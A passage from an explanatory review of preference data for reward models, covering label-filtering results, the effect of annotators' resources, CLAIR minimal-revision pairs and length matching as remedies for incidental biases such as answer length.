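| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on human-checked pairs | 84% | 88% |
| The last two together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models did not help, probably because they shared many errors. The newer filters agreed with people far more often. In a separate run without human-labelled examples to guide the judges, the reward model averaged 74.2% after eight rounds, compared with 79.0% when the judges had examples. Reversing rejected labels and adding them back raised the result to 83.0% with the examples, but only to 74.5% without them.

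The resources annotators have when checking labels also affect how much a reward model improves. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average from 71.0% to 71.4%. Labels from annotators who also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and language-model assistants raised it from 71.0% to 74.2%. But language models had drafted those guidelines, so the human checks were not fully independent of model preferences.

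Liu and colleagues conclude that their filter reduces systematic bias. High agreement with people supports this for errors that people notice, but it cannot reveal a preference that the annotators share, such as the preference for typical wording found in human labels. The agreement rates also do not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

### Pairs with fewer differences

Another remedy is to make the two answers alike except in quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CLAIR, which takes an answer from the model to be trained and uses a stronger model to improve it with as few changes as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the chosen one. The two answers then have fewer incidental differences that the model could learn in training.

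They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. The chosen and rejected answers shared 43.1% of their distinct tokens under CLAIR, 39.1% when a judge picked between two answers from the same model, and 24.4% when the stronger model wrote the chosen answer from scratch. CLAIR gave the best results. Combined with a new training loss, it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions, by 7.65% and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison between CLAIR and the answers written from scratch is the most informative, because the same strong model wrote the chosen answers in both datasets.

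These revisions are still far from minimal. In one published example, the revision corrects a count of restaurants in Paris from two to three but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on such pairs could learn to count correctly, to embellish, or both. The labels are also circular, because the revision is always labelled as preferred and the revising model determines what counts as an improvement.

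Matching the lengths of the two answers in each pair would remove length as a way to tell them apart. In the closest test among the studies discussed here, Singhal and colleagues balanced how often longer and shorter answers won, but left length differences within pairs. Their results were mixed. Strict length matching would discard pairs in which the better answer is longer because it includes something the person needs.
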